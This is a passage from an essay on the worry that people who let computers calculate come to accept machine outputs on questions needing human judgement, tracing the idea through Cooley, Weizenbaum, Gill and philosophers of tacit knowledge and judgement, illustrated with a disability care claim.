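# The slippery slope from calculation to judgement in automated decisions

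## Cooley's warning and the terms of the question

The slippery slope from calculation to judgement is a warning that people who let computers do their calculations will gradually come to accept the computers' results on questions that calculation cannot settle. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the engineer Mike Cooley in the 1970s and 1980s. It now applies to the software that public offices, courts, hospitals and armies use to sort, score and decide cases.

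### One claim, two kinds of question

Suppose a woman with a progressive illness applies for a disability benefit that helps with the cost of care at home. Someone has to establish whether her income falls below the limit by adding her part-time wages to her pension, subtracting the allowed deductions, and comparing the total with a threshold. Everyone who does this correctly from the same records gets the same figure. Someone also has to decide how much help she needs. She can dress herself on most mornings, but not all. Her daughter comes on weekdays and is close to exhaustion. The woman would rather struggle with the stairs than have a stranger in the house. The rules require the official to consider such facts but don't specify how much help they justify.

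Working out her income is *calculation*, which means applying a fixed or learned procedure to recorded inputs to produce an output. The arithmetic of an income test is a fixed procedure. A statistical model with weights fitted to thousands of past claims is a learned one, and running it on a new claim is still calculation. Deciding how much help she needs is *judgement*, which means deciding a particular case that rules and data do not settle, by weighing considerations and answering for the result. An official who grants ten hours of care a week has to be able to explain to the claimant, a manager or a tribunal why it is ten and not fifteen.

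Whether a question calls for calculation or judgement has little to do with how difficult it is. Irregular earnings from three employers can make the income test very hard to apply, but it still has one right answer. The question of need calls for judgement even when it is easy, as it may be if the claimant plainly cannot be left alone.

The philosopher James Moor drew a related distinction between decisions with clear standards, which an observer can score right or wrong, and decisions with unclear or "fuzzy" standards, which an observer can assess only by the reasons given. An auditor can count the office's mistakes about the woman's income by recomputing it, but can't count mistakes that way for the decision about her ten hours of care. A published error rate for care decisions would measure how often they disagreed with somebody, perhaps a second official, or with a *proxy*, a measurable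 quantity used in place of what the decision is about. For example, the distance she can walk without stopping is a proxy for her need that is easy to record but doesn't take her daughter into account.

An *automated decision* takes effect without a person deciding the individual case, as when the system compares the claimant's income with the threshold and sends the refusal letter. In *decision support*, the system gives a score, a classification or a draft to a person who makes the decision. For example, the program may propose eight hours, and a caseworker may grant eight, ten or none. The caseworker has an *override*, the power to replace the system's output with a different decision. Where the law allows either eight hours or ten, the office also has *discretion*, a legal power to choose among lawful outcomes.

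These labels describe the formal arrangement, in which a caseworker who has approved every proposal for two years is still the person who decides. Cooley's warning is about how someone ends up in that position.

### What Cooley saw in the drawing office

Mike Cooley (1934–2020) came to the question from manufacturing. He trained as a welder and fitter at a sugar factory in the west of Ireland, studied mechanical engineering in Germany, and in 1962 joined Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft equipment, as a design engineer. He later took a doctorate in computer-aided design, so he had expert knowledge of the technology he later criticised. He also chaired the local branch of the technical staff's union.

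Outside engineering, Cooley is best known for the Lucas Plan, whose story he told in his *Acceptance speech* for the 1981 Right Livelihood Award. Lucas's aerospace division had taken over smaller firms and grown to seventeen plants and some 18,000 workers, who expected closures. Shop stewards formed a committee that brought together the company's most senior technologists and people from the shop floor. In 1972 they occupied a London plant that the company meant to shut, and lost. One worker then asked why they could not use their skills to make things the community needed. The committee asked 180 outside authorities for ideas, but by Cooley's account only three sent anything useful. It then asked its own members, who made about 150 proposals, including a portable kidney machine, a heat pump and a bus that could also run on rails. The committee published the plan in 1976. Management eventually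 rejected it, according to the obituary of Cooley by Right Livelihood, the foundation behind the award, but the plan had a wide influence on the labour movement in Britain and abroad.

While building the road-rail bus, the plan's makers learned something about knowledge that bears on automated decisions. They needed a size for an axle. A stress analyst like Cooley would normally derive it from a long formula, test the part, and adjust the mathematics if the part failed. Instead they asked a skilled worker, who said 35 millimetres, and an axle of that size worked. Cooley explained this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term *tacit knowledge*, which means what a skilled person knows how to do but cannot fully state as rules. The formula might well have given 35 millimetres too, but the worker reached a sound answer without leaving any written steps for a programmer to copy.

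Cooley thought the computers arriving in drawing offices cut designers off from that kind of knowledge. His best-known example from the speech is an igniter for an afterburner, a part rather like a spark plug. Its designer belonged to the first generation that had never worked with physical parts and knew them only as X, Y and Z co-ordinates. He put the decimal point one place too far to the right. The shop-floor workers, who by then were also less skilled than their predecessors, found material ten times bigger in every direction and made the part, which would have had about a thousand times the intended volume. They carried it upstairs and slammed it down on his desk, and he did not see that anything was wrong.

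Cooley gave the story no date, place or name, so it is weak evidence. The size of an igniter has a clear standard. A person made the error, and the equipment carried it through unchanged. The designer lacked the sense of scale to see, before any checking, that the answer was absurd. The story is therefore an example of people who can no longer question a result, not of a machine settling a matter of judgement. Cooley's readers need to keep the two apart because the first can happen without the second.

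He also objected to the pace of computer-aided design. He told his audience that the computer handles the quantitative side so quickly that it can increase the rate at which the designer must make qualitative decisions by 1,800 per cent. He said creativity falls by 30 per cent in the first hour of such work and by 80 per cent in the second. He named no study for these figures, and putting a percentage on creativity is at odds with his criticism of quantification, but his point does not depend on the numbers. A person who must give an opinion every few seconds to keep up with a machine will soon give whatever opinion lets the work continue. A caseworker's daily quota can create the same pressure.

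Cooley made the wider case in his book *Architect or Bee?* (1980), which The Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary* describes as a critique of the automation and computerisation of engineering work. The title alludes to Karl Marx's observation that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect imagines the building before constructing it. Cooley feared that people would come to behave like bees, reacting to systems that others had specified for them.

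The troubles of an aircraft-parts firm matter to a benefit office partly because, as Cooley (1987) argued in *Human Centred Systems*, the machines and forms of organisation that engineers develop for manufacturing often become the model for systems design everywhere else. He added that the loss of skill that followed them was spreading from the shop floor to intellectual work. In his later book *Delinquent Genius* he extended the point to hospitals, hotels and schools. *A Discourse on AI and Society* (O'Neill, Stapleton and colleagues, 2020), a survey paper built around Cooley's work, traces this factory model to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed manual tasks to find the "one best way" of doing each. A formula for care hours is also a "one best way". It should give the same answer whichever official is on duty, which is a real attraction when officials differ.

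### The argument of 2007

Cooley gave the warning its most compact form late in life. *From judgment to calculation* (Cooley, 2007) begins by claiming that people regard a system or process as scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and quantitative, as they take the natural sciences to be. Cooley does not need this to be true of how scientists work. Polanyi, whom he cites, had argued that scientists rely on tacit knowledge all the time.

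From this, Cooley concludes that anything intuitive, subjective or tacit fails the test by definition, along with rules of thumb and even dreams. He thinks these capacities are peculiarly human. His conclusion follows if the three-part test applies to every stage of a process. But an engineer can dream up a design and then test it by repeatable measurement, and nobody calls the result unscientific. The exclusion matters when no later measurement can confirm a hunch, as happens where standards are unclear. A caseworker who senses that a claimant is hiding how bad things are has no measurement to support that hunch, while the claimant's score is given to two decimal places.

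Cooley then makes the causal claim on which his whole argument rests. As calculation displaces judgement, he writes, the result in some cases is "an abject dependency on the machine", and people can no longer dispute or even query its output. He limits the claim to "some cases", but he treats several different inabilities as one. The designer with the giant igniter lacked the knowledge to see a mistake. A caseworker might see the mistake but lack the time to write it up or the authority to change the result, or might expect a manager to side with the computer. These problems need different remedies. Training would help the designer but not a caseworker whose manager punishes every departure from the score. How often each problem occurs is an empirical question that an argument from the prestige of science cannot settle.

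Cooley draws the moral conclusion that to tolerate such a situation "could be seen as an abdication of professional responsibility". It seems unfair to blame people for failing to do what they cannot do, but the word "tolerate" partly resolves this difficulty. On this reading, the fault comes earlier, when the profession or the office accepts an arrangement in which nobody will be able to object. A caseworker who signs an indefensible score may then be less to blame than the managers who set the quota and the professional body that did not protest.

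Cooley also passes on a saying from people who work in complex technical fields: those who make the best use of computers already know roughly what the answer is before the calculation. This is a practical test of whether someone can safely rely on a computer. An engineer who expects a part the size of a thumb will notice one the size of a bucket. Similarly, an official who expects the woman's income to be about 900 pounds a month will query 9,000. The test works less well for her need for care. If the official had ten hours in mind and the system proposes four, either or both may be wrong, and no further arithmetic will show which. The official's estimate is still useful as a reason to look again, but it cannot work as a check in the way that the engineer's does. The test is therefore a better safeguard where the standards are clear.

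### Weizenbaum's "ought not"

The title of the 2007 paper repeats the subtitle of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written ELIZA in 1966, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's typed remarks into questions. He meant it to make people more aware of what computers could not do, and its reception disturbed him. *From judgment to calculation* (Gill, 2019), an editorial in memory of Weizenbaum and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, recounts that psychotherapists greeted the program with enthusiasm. They imagined a system that could handle several hundred patients an hour where hospitals were short of staff. To make the idea respectable, they described the human therapist as an information processor who applies decision rules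 to reach short-range and long-range goals.

People redescribe the work in this way before they introduce any machine. Anyone who accepts that a therapist or caseworker is someone who applies rules to information has already conceded most of the argument, because a computer that applies rules to information then does the same job, only faster.

Weizenbaum's reply applied even to machines that perform well. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), a short study of his thought, quotes the central passages. Weizenbaum allowed that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that they can flip coins in far more sophisticated ways than the most patient person could. But he wrote, "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks." A computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but "always and necessarily" on grounds that nobody ought to accept. The limits of what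 computers should do are therefore ethical, and neither mathematics nor engineering can locate them. He concluded that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

This means that a system could wrong the woman with the care claim even if it proposed exactly the ten hours that a thoughtful caseworker would have granted. If it proposed ten hours because people in her postcode with her diagnosis have tended to manage on that amount, then nobody has considered her mornings or her daughter.

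Two strands in the passage conflict. "Always and necessarily" suggests that no improvement could ever make the machine's grounds acceptable, while "now", in the conclusion about wisdom, suggests that the ban would lapse if somebody built a wise computer. Elsewhere in the book Weizenbaum leans towards the stricter view, writing that "judgment" is the wrong word for what a computer does, because it reaches its decision by logic alone and could have reached no other. That description fits the programs of 1976 but fits present AI models less well, since many of them choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question in two ways. They still apply a procedure to an input, however, and so calculate in the sense defined above. Berry thinks the ethical strand is the lasting one. He proposes treating some questions as "uncomputable" in a social sense, meaning that a computer could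 produce an answer but a society decides that it should not. Moor replied to Weizenbaum that the matter should depend largely on how competently the computer decides.

Cooley took ideas as well as a title from Weizenbaum's book. His paper cites a page on which Weizenbaum quotes the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote in 1892 that the scientific man must above all "strive at self-elimination in his judgments". Weizenbaum commented that this urges a person to become an instrument, a machine, and that the computer arrived in a culture that had already accepted this ideal. Cooley opens with recognisably the same diagnosis, that only what is predictable, repeatable and quantifiable is counted as science.

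Weizenbaum and Cooley disagree about what is wrong with the result. Weizenbaum objects to handing over certain decisions at all, whatever the consequences. Cooley's case rests on the observable effects on the people who remain in their jobs. If research found that caseworkers with a scoring system still disagreed with it freely and for good reasons, Cooley's objection would be much weaker, but Weizenbaum could accept the finding and still hold that the score should never have been there. Confusing these positions causes much of the misunderstanding in debates about automated decisions, where one side cites accuracy figures that do not sway the other.

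In a 1985 interview that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum also said he feared that people would turn over "inherently human problems" to computers, and gave social and political problems as examples. Deciding who gets help from the state, and how much, is a clear case of such a problem.

### Two wordings for one movement

Weizenbaum and Cooley both wrote "from judgment to calculation". The phrase about a slippery slope reverses the order, and it comes from Karamjit Gill, the editor of the journal *AI & Society*. In a 2019 editorial, Gill wrote that meeting Weizenbaum on a visit to MIT in 1985 led him to start the journal, and that the turn from judgment to calculation remained one of its driving concerns. Cooley was the journal's founding chairman. "From judgment to calculation" appeared in the titles of both Gill's editorial and Cooley's paper in the journal's 2007 birthday issue, according to the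 contents list in McCarty (2007), *new publication*, an announcement to an academic mailing list.

Cooley died in September 2020. The following month, Gill (2020) paid tribute to him in *Strange affair of man with the machine* and warned of "the slippery slope of calculation to judgment". The phrase does not appear in Cooley's 1981 speech, in "Insulting Machines", the 2013 poem that supplies the opening lines of Gill's tribute, or in the abstract of his 2007 paper, whose title reverses the order to go from judgment to calculation. On this evidence, the wording is Gill's, though the worry came from Cooley and Weizenbaum.

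The poem does contain the idea of a gradual slide. Its speaker describes people gazing into a pool of technology like Narcissus, "setting out as participants and metamorphosing into victims". The speaker also complains that people demean tacit knowledge and revere propositional knowledge, the same exclusion described in the 2007 paper, and asks whether the machine's superior calculus would pass the "Sullenberger Hudson river test". The test refers to Chesley Sullenberger, the airline pilot who lost both engines over New York in 2009 and landed safely on the river.

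The two wordings describe the same change, one by what the office loses and the other by what the software gains. In the benefit office, the change might take ten years. At first the computer totals incomes and the caseworkers decide on care. Then the office adds a questionnaire, and the computer turns the answers into points, for information only. Later a manager asks caseworkers to explain any award that departs from the points. In the end the points fix the hours of care, and the caseworkers check that the form is complete. A caseworker who lived through this would say that her job had gone from judgement to calculation, while an engineer who maintained the system would say that the software had gone from calculation to judgement.

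The engineer's version needs one correction, because the system never judges in the sense defined earlier. It weighs nothing and answers to nobody. It calculates in the tenth year just as it did in the first, but its calculation now settles a matter that calls for judgement. *Drift* is a convenient word for this gradual extension of a system from calculating inputs to settling matters of judgement.

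Gill had used the reversed phrase before the tribute, with a somewhat different meaning. In the 2019 editorial, "calculation to judgement" names a theory, the computational model, in which data are used to compute a judgement. He contrasts this with skilled practitioners who turn raw data into information and then into knowledge, and who judge at each stage whether the material is accurate, relevant and acceptable before anyone acts. He holds that human judgement finds coherence among conflicting possibilities and does not reduce to calculation, though he asserts this more than he argues for it. The drift also does not depend on the theory, because a backlog can push an office down the slope even if nobody there believes that judgement is computation.

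Gill also gives the shortest statement of the warning. In *Actionable ethics*, Gill (2022) writes that automation puts people in the predicament "of accepting the calculation of the machine without judgement", and he credits the thought to Cooley. O'Neill and colleagues, including Gill, had used nearly the same sentence two years earlier.

Anyone who warns of a slippery slope has to explain why taking one step makes the next more likely. Showing that the first step is harmless and the last objectionable is not enough, because plenty of offices total incomes by computer and never go further. Cooley proposes that the cause is dependency, with each year of using the machine leaving people less able to question it and so less able to refuse the next extension. This explanation is plausible and can be tested, but dependency may not be the only cause. In the imagined office, the manager's request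 for explanations contributed as much as anyone's loss of skill.

### Quantities for the machine, qualities for the person

Cooley never proposed to do without computers. The alternative he worked on for decades went by the name of human-centred systems, meaning technology that its designers build around the skill of the person who uses it. His speech of 1981 gives the reasoning. The human being is slow, inconsistent and unreliable, and highly creative; the machine is fast, consistent and reliable, and not creative at all. The sensible course is to let the machine handle the quantitative elements of a task and leave the qualitative judgements to the person. (Whether "not creative at all" still holds of machines in 2026 is doubtful, given the open problems in mathematics that AI has lately solved. The case for the division does not stand or fall with it, since answering to a claimant for a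 decision is a different thing from being inventive.)

His worked example was a lathe. Numerical control, in which a program drives the tool and the operator watches, was then in fashion. Cooley quoted a trade journal's claim that the ideal worker for such machines had a mental age of twelve. His group started from a conventional lathe and studied what a skilled turner does with it. They found 180 elements of skill, and designed a way of linking person and machine that kept the turner's tacit knowledge in use. For instance, the turner would judge how rigid the whole set-up was, and the machine would work with that estimate. Cooley reported that the design was possible, but he didn't give the figures a factory manager would have asked for first, which were its output and cost compared with a numerically controlled lathe.

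Under the same division, a computer in the benefit office would total the woman's income, check it against the tax records and identify any missing document, while a caseworker would visit her and decide on her hours of care. One difficulty follows from Cooley's own observations about tempo. If the computer finishes the financial side of forty claims before lunch, forty people are waiting for a decision about care, and the caseworker, like the designer working at his machine's pace, has no time to think. A human-centred system has to leave the judgements to a person and also limit how quickly that person must make them.

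The other difficulty is the direction in which information flows. On Cooley's lathe, the turner judges first and the machine calculates from his judgement. With decision support in a public office, the machine usually calculates first, and the person then judges with the answer already on the screen. Both arrangements leave the calculation to the computer, but only the turner has to form his own view before the machine produces an answer.

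## Whether judgement is different in kind from calculation

Cooley gave the calculations to the lathe and the judgements to the turner because he thought machines were bad at judgement. If that is only a shortcoming of the machines, they should take over more of the judgements each time they improve. But if judgement differs in kind from calculation, improving a machine's calculations does not give it judgement. Philosophers have traced the difference to skill that nobody can put into words, to applying a rule, to caring about the outcome, or to working out what to aim for. Some of their accounts implied that computers would fail at certain tasks, but they have since succeeded. Others would hold even if a machine's answers were always as good as a person's.

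### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi gave the account closest to Cooley's own. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a false theory of how she does it. Polanyi thought this happens because people attend to a whole while relying on parts that they don't attend to. Someone who reads a friend's mood attends to the mood and relies on small movements of the face. Turning attention to the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

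Polanyi thought much professional knowledge was of this kind. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but a student learns to recognise them only at the bedside. The teacher points to examples, and the student has to discover what they have in common, because the teacher has not managed to put it into words. In the same way, an experienced caseworker may see from how a claimant gets out of her chair that she is worse than she admits.

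To turn this into an argument about computers, one has to add the premise that a computer can use only what somebody has stated for it. The argument is then that skilled judgement depends on knowledge its owner cannot state, so a computer cannot exercise it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus supplied the missing premise in the 1960s. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had hired him to assess its work on AI under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Simon had written that "intuition" and "judgment" were becoming less mysterious as researchers came to understand the rules of thumb that people use. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) replied that digital computers need discrete, unambiguous information, which everyday life does not provide.

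His example was a bet on a horse race. A program can take account of the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, and might do better than an average punter on those facts alone. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A person keeps such possibilities at the edge of awareness and considers one when it matters. A program could not examine every possibly relevant fact, because it would never finish. If it excluded some in advance, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

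Dreyfus predicted from this that programs could master simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, but would make only slight progress at chess, go and the harder kinds of theorem-proving, and none at tasks such as using natural language. The record so far supported him, since in 1960 the chess program written by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Newell and Simon still criticised the report vigorously.

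Computers have passed all of these limits. Programs beat the best human players at chess and go, and AI models can converse, translate and solve open problems in mathematics. Dreyfus was wrong about these limits, though Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years was too early by more than half a century.

Dreyfus allowed for an exception. He thought further progress would need a different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain, and he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that worked naturally with patterns, concepts and vague similarities. That is a fair description of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models. Even with the exception, his prediction was not quite right, because these networks run on digital computers, which he had ruled out.

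He wrongly inferred that a machine built from discrete parts must handle meanings as discrete items. A neural network stores ordinary numbers, but it represents a word by thousands of graded values, which shift with the words around it. Usually no single number stands for "the jockey has quarrelled with the owner". The network can therefore use exact arithmetic to represent a meaning as vague as the sentence requires.

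People who think the mind is a kind of computer had long expected something like this. In their view, what feels like intuition is calculation that we can't observe in ourselves. The philosopher Jerry Fodor said that "thinking is computation". Hilary Putnam described the related idea that a robot, a human being and a creature with a silicon chemistry could all work in much the same way at the right level of description. The success of neural networks shows that calculation can produce results that look intuitive, though it doesn't prove that brains work this way.

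Machine learning refutes the premise that a computer can use only what somebody has stated. In the simplest case, programmers give a neural network an example, compare its output with a recorded answer, and have the software adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the network can classify new cases by features that nobody listed and perhaps nobody could. Polanyi reported a similar kind of learning in people. Experimenters showed subjects nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects began to expect a shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. They had learned a pattern from examples without being able to state it, as a neural network does, so tacit knowledge no longer separates people from machines.

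The part of the argument that still holds concerns the examples a network learns from. When a network learns to recognise a disease, a later test can show whether each diagnosis was right. For hours of care, the only recorded answer is the number an official awarded. A network trained on past awards learns to predict what officials do, and it reproduces their haste and meanness along with their skill. It may acquire all their tacit knowledge, but it cannot learn from the records whether they decided well.

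### Rules for applying rules

Another argument, more than two centuries old, comes from Immanuel Kant. Suppose the care rules award help to anyone who "cannot dress without difficulty". A claimant can dress herself, but it takes her forty minutes and she then has to lie down. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as difficulty. The office might issue guidance that difficulty includes exhaustion, but then somebody has to decide whether lying down for ten minutes shows exhaustion, and a further note on exhaustion would need interpreting too.

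Allison (2001) sets out Kant's reasoning in *Kant's Theory of Taste*. To use a rule, a person has to tell whether the case in hand falls under it. If that always took another rule, the second rule would need a third, and so on without end. So at some point the person must simply see that the case falls under the rule. Kant called this capacity judgement, and described it as a "peculiar talent which can be practiced only, and cannot be taught". He limited the claim to general logic, which ignores what our thoughts are about. He believed that philosophy could specify in advance how a few basic concepts, such as cause, apply to experience, but this does not help an official decide what counts as "difficulty".

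Dreyfus found the same regress in programming. A program that solves messy problems has to separate the essential facts from the inessential ones. If a second program makes that separation, it needs a standard of its own, and the regress ends only when a programmer supplies one.

The regress is a sound argument that no rulebook, however long, could settle every case, but it gives little reason to think machines cannot judge, because a machine also stops the regress. A thermostat set to 18 degrees turns on the heating without a further rule for applying its own, and a trained network labels a claimant as exhausted in the same way. Since a thermostat does not judge, judging must involve more than applying a rule without a further one.

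A thermostat plainly doesn't exercise judgement, so judgement must involve something beyond calculation. It seems to include choosing a standard and noticing when that standard no longer fits. Somebody decided that 18 degrees was warm enough. If the room becomes a nursery for premature babies, somebody has to notice that the setting is now wrong, because the thermostat can't detect this even when it is working properly.

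Kant later described a kind of judgement that comes closer to this, which he called reflective judgement. The person has only a particular case and must find the general idea that fits it, whereas in determinative judgement the person already has the general rule and decides whether the case falls under it. A claimant who would rather struggle with the stairs than have a stranger in the house might be stubborn, frightened, or making a reasonable choice about her privacy. The office should respond differently in each case.

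Current AI models can do at least the outward part of this. Given the claimant's letter, a model can suggest all three descriptions and argue for one. The regress therefore does not show that machines can never cope with a case their rules did not foresee.

### Having something at stake

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith offered an account that depends much less on what machines can produce. He called what computers do *reckoning*, by which he meant manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. He reserved *judgment* for deliberation that is committed to the world and grounded in ethical responsibility.

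Smith argued that someone who judges must accept that the facts decide whether her view is right, and so must distinguish the claimant from the file about the claimant. She must also care about the difference, since otherwise a false file would serve as well as a true one. She can care only if something matters to her, and Smith held that nothing matters to a present-day computer. It therefore reckons but does not judge, even when all its answers are right. He saw no way for current methods to produce a machine that judges, though he did not claim that only human beings could ever judge.

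Machine learning doesn't change this argument. Training changes how a system gets its procedure and how well the procedure works, but it doesn't give the system a reason to care if the claimant falls on the stairs. The "reward" in some training methods is a number the software uses to adjust the network's weights, not something the network wants. A rise in accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent wouldn't affect any of Smith's four steps.

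Some of Smith's conditions look less secure than they did in 2019. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects its work is, in effect, revising its earlier description to fit the world. Models can also distinguish what has happened from what might happen. If the conditions are treated as tests of behaviour, machines now meet some of them. But behaviour is a poor guide to whether anything matters to a machine, because a model that has learned from human writing can express concern for the claimant whether or not it has any.

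The argument doesn't depend on how well computers perform, so it is hard to refute and equally hard to confirm. Smith infers that nothing matters to a computer from how computers work. But human concern also arises from a physical process, and nobody has established which physical processes produce it.

Another objection is that the standard is too high for people. By the fortieth file of the day, a caseworker may apply the points table without thinking about the person whose file it is. By Smith's definition, she too is only reckoning. One can answer that a standard people often fail to meet can still be the right one to hold them to. It makes sense to reproach the caseworker, since her manager can tell her that she should have thought about the person, and she can be ashamed that she did not.

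Weizenbaum had already granted in 1976 that a computer might reach the correct decision, and he objected anyway, so the appeal to stakes is not a recent response to machines' success. A sceptic might suspect that it is, because there is some precedent for raising the standard once a machine meets it. Feats of mental arithmetic once passed for signs of genius, and they lost that status after machines could do the sums.

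### Working out what to aim for

Other writers look at what a person does while deciding. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, take their idea of judgement from the American philosopher John Dewey. For Dewey, to judge is to imagine what each possible action would be like and to choose with the aim of improving the situation. This takes empathy as well as reasoning. It also includes finding out which values are at stake, because people often don't know what they care about most until they have thought through the case.

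Reckoning, as Moser and colleagues use Smith's term, has to start from goals and values that somebody has already fixed, so it can't decide what those should be. Their example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when some governments kept questioning their data and weighing the social costs of each restriction, while others set their measures directly from figures such as infection rates and hospital capacity.

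The philosopher Jeff Malpas rejects the common assumption that judgement is fundamentally a quantitative process, and says that facts always require interpretation. If he is right, judgement is needed before any calculation starts. For example, before a computer can add up a claimant's points, somebody has to decide whether "manages the stairs, slowly" is a yes or a no.

The legal scholar Pasquale, in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, applies similar reasoning to doctors and teachers. He objects to reductionism and functionalism among people who want to automate such work. Reductionists break a profession into jobs, the jobs into tasks, and the tasks into steps that a machine can carry out. Functionalists assume that the work has a single agreed purpose, so that anything that achieves it can replace the professional. But a school might exist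 to prepare workers, to form citizens or to teach an appreciation of music, and doing more of one can mean doing less of another.

Pasquale's clearest case is a patient with advanced heart failure. Open-heart surgery offers a 10 per cent chance of eleven more months. Without surgery, the patient will probably die within three months. Pasquale calls the choice "computationally intractable", which is misleading, because the arithmetic is easy. If the other 90 per cent of patients died during the operation, surgery would give an average of 1.1 months. A patient who wanted the longest expected life might well refuse it, but one whose first grandchild is due in five months might accept, because only surgery offers a real chance of living to see the birth. The patient can't use arithmetic to decide which of these to want. Pasquale adds that doctors can't easily identify such cases in advance, so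 automating the "routine" ones would remove many of the chances doctors have to discover that a case isn't routine.

Moser and colleagues describe reckoning as insensitive to context, which no longer fits AI in late 2026. A current model can ask the heart patient what she hopes to live for, and mention the grandchild before she does. It can reconsider its advice when she answers, without having been given a formula for weighing a birth against a month of life. Their account underestimated what machines could contribute to such a conversation.

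Current models also give reasons for their answers, which earlier statistical systems could not do. A model's stated reasons may not describe what actually produced its answer, but the same is true of people. Polanyi's cyclist can be quite wrong about how she stays upright, and people often justify a decision only after they have made it.

A better reply is that a person who gives a reason commits herself to applying it in similar cases. An official might tell a claimant that she added two hours because the daughter is exhausted. If she ignores an exhausted daughter in the next case, a colleague can accuse her of inconsistency, and she has to change her decision or explain the difference. A model can write the same sentence and may even apply the reason consistently, but it is not clear that anyone has made a commitment. An office could stand behind the model's reasons, but then the office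 would be making the commitment.

The mathematical proofs show that a machine can do original reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about judgement than they may seem. Proofs have an unusually clear standard of correctness, since a program can check them line by line, and no such program could confirm that the heart patient chose well.

### How calculation can replace something it is unlike

Critics of automation often say both that judgement is nothing like calculation and that calculation is replacing it. If the two are so different, it is unclear how one can replace the other.

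One view is that calculation always depends on judgement. An algorithm has no purpose of its own, and its output means nothing until people connect it with something they want to know or do. People also have to choose its data, categories and goals, and these judgements are built into the system. Anyone who acts on the output relies on them without examining them again, much as people rely on a prejudice that once had a reason behind it. Hannah Arendt wrote of the American officials who planned the Vietnam War that they "did not judge; they calculated". On this view she was mistaken, because the planners did make a judgement, though a bad one, that their figures represented the war adequately.

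This answer is useful because it draws attention to the people who set the rules, who would otherwise go unnoticed. In a benefit office that awards care by points, a claimant who says "the computer refused me" overlooks the person who decided that needing help with washing was worth four points and a daughter's tiredness was worth none.

For the office as a whole, judgement has only moved elsewhere, but the worry remains for the individual claimant because nobody has judged her particular case. The designer judged claimants in general, perhaps years ago, and has never heard of her. With a learned model, it is also harder to say where the judgement went. The judgements built into the model include thousands of old awards by officials who did not know they were setting a standard, so even an office that wanted to publish them could not make a complete list.

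A simpler solution is to distinguish two senses of "replace", doing the same thing as something and only filling its place. A recording can replace a pianist in a restaurant in the second sense, though it doesn't play the piano, and the diners may not notice. A points score can likewise fill the place of a judgement in a procedure without having to be a judgement, because the next step needs only a number of hours, whatever its source.

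The therapists who welcomed ELIZA made such a swap easier by describing their own work as rule-following. Moser and colleagues call this "ontological assimilation", in which a judgement loses whatever doesn't fit an algorithm's fixed values and measurable facts. One of their examples is the fitness watch, which turns health into a set of readings and encourages its wearer to improve them. Once health is understood as those readings, the watch seems to measure it exactly.

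Whether a substitution does harm depends on who uses the machine as well as what the machine does. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) treats AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of a person's mental work, which is broad enough to include an abacus. The artefact can enhance the person's abilities, replace some of the work without affecting those abilities, or, harmfully, displace them. A child who uses a calculator before learning to add gets the right totals but doesn't learn addition, while an adult who can already add loses nothing by using one for the same sums. This fits Cooley's fear about designers who had never handled the parts they drew. Similarly, a score could leave an experienced caseworker's judgement intact but prevent a new recruit from developing any.

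### Producing an answer, judging and deciding

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether a machine can produce the answer that a good judge would give. Experiments can test this, and predictions that machines would fail have often been wrong. Where standards are unclear, though, the experimenters must first agree on what counts as a good answer.

Whether a machine judges depends on what judging means. If it means recognising patterns that nobody can state, machines already do it. If it also requires that something matters to the judge, or that the judge can be held to the reasons she gives, good answers alone don't show that a machine judges. Someone who believes that thought is computation may expect machines to meet those conditions eventually, but would still need to show that they had.

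Whether a machine may decide is a moral and legal question, and its ability to calculate or judge doesn't settle it. Some places resolve a tied election by drawing lots. A draw involves no judgement of the candidates, but the voters accept the result because the law set that method in advance. Conversely, a retired caseworker may be a better judge of a claimant's needs than anyone still in the office, but she has no power to award care.

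## How a system built to calculate comes to make judgements

An office can end up letting a machine decide without anyone having chosen that. People use a slippery slope argument to explain how this happens. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes three parts of such an argument: a first step that seems acceptable, an outcome that does not, and a mechanism by which the step makes the outcome easier to reach. In Cooley's warning, the mechanism is dependency on the machine, but there may be others.

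The slippery slope argument has a conceptual and a causal version. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) cites the philosopher Douglas Walton, who called the conceptual version "sorites", after the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so it is hard to say when the heap is gone. Similarly, counting the bedrooms in a flat is calculation, but somebody has to decide whether a windowless box room is a bedroom, and whether a teenager could reasonably sleep there. No sharp line separates the count from the judgement, but that does not make them the same.

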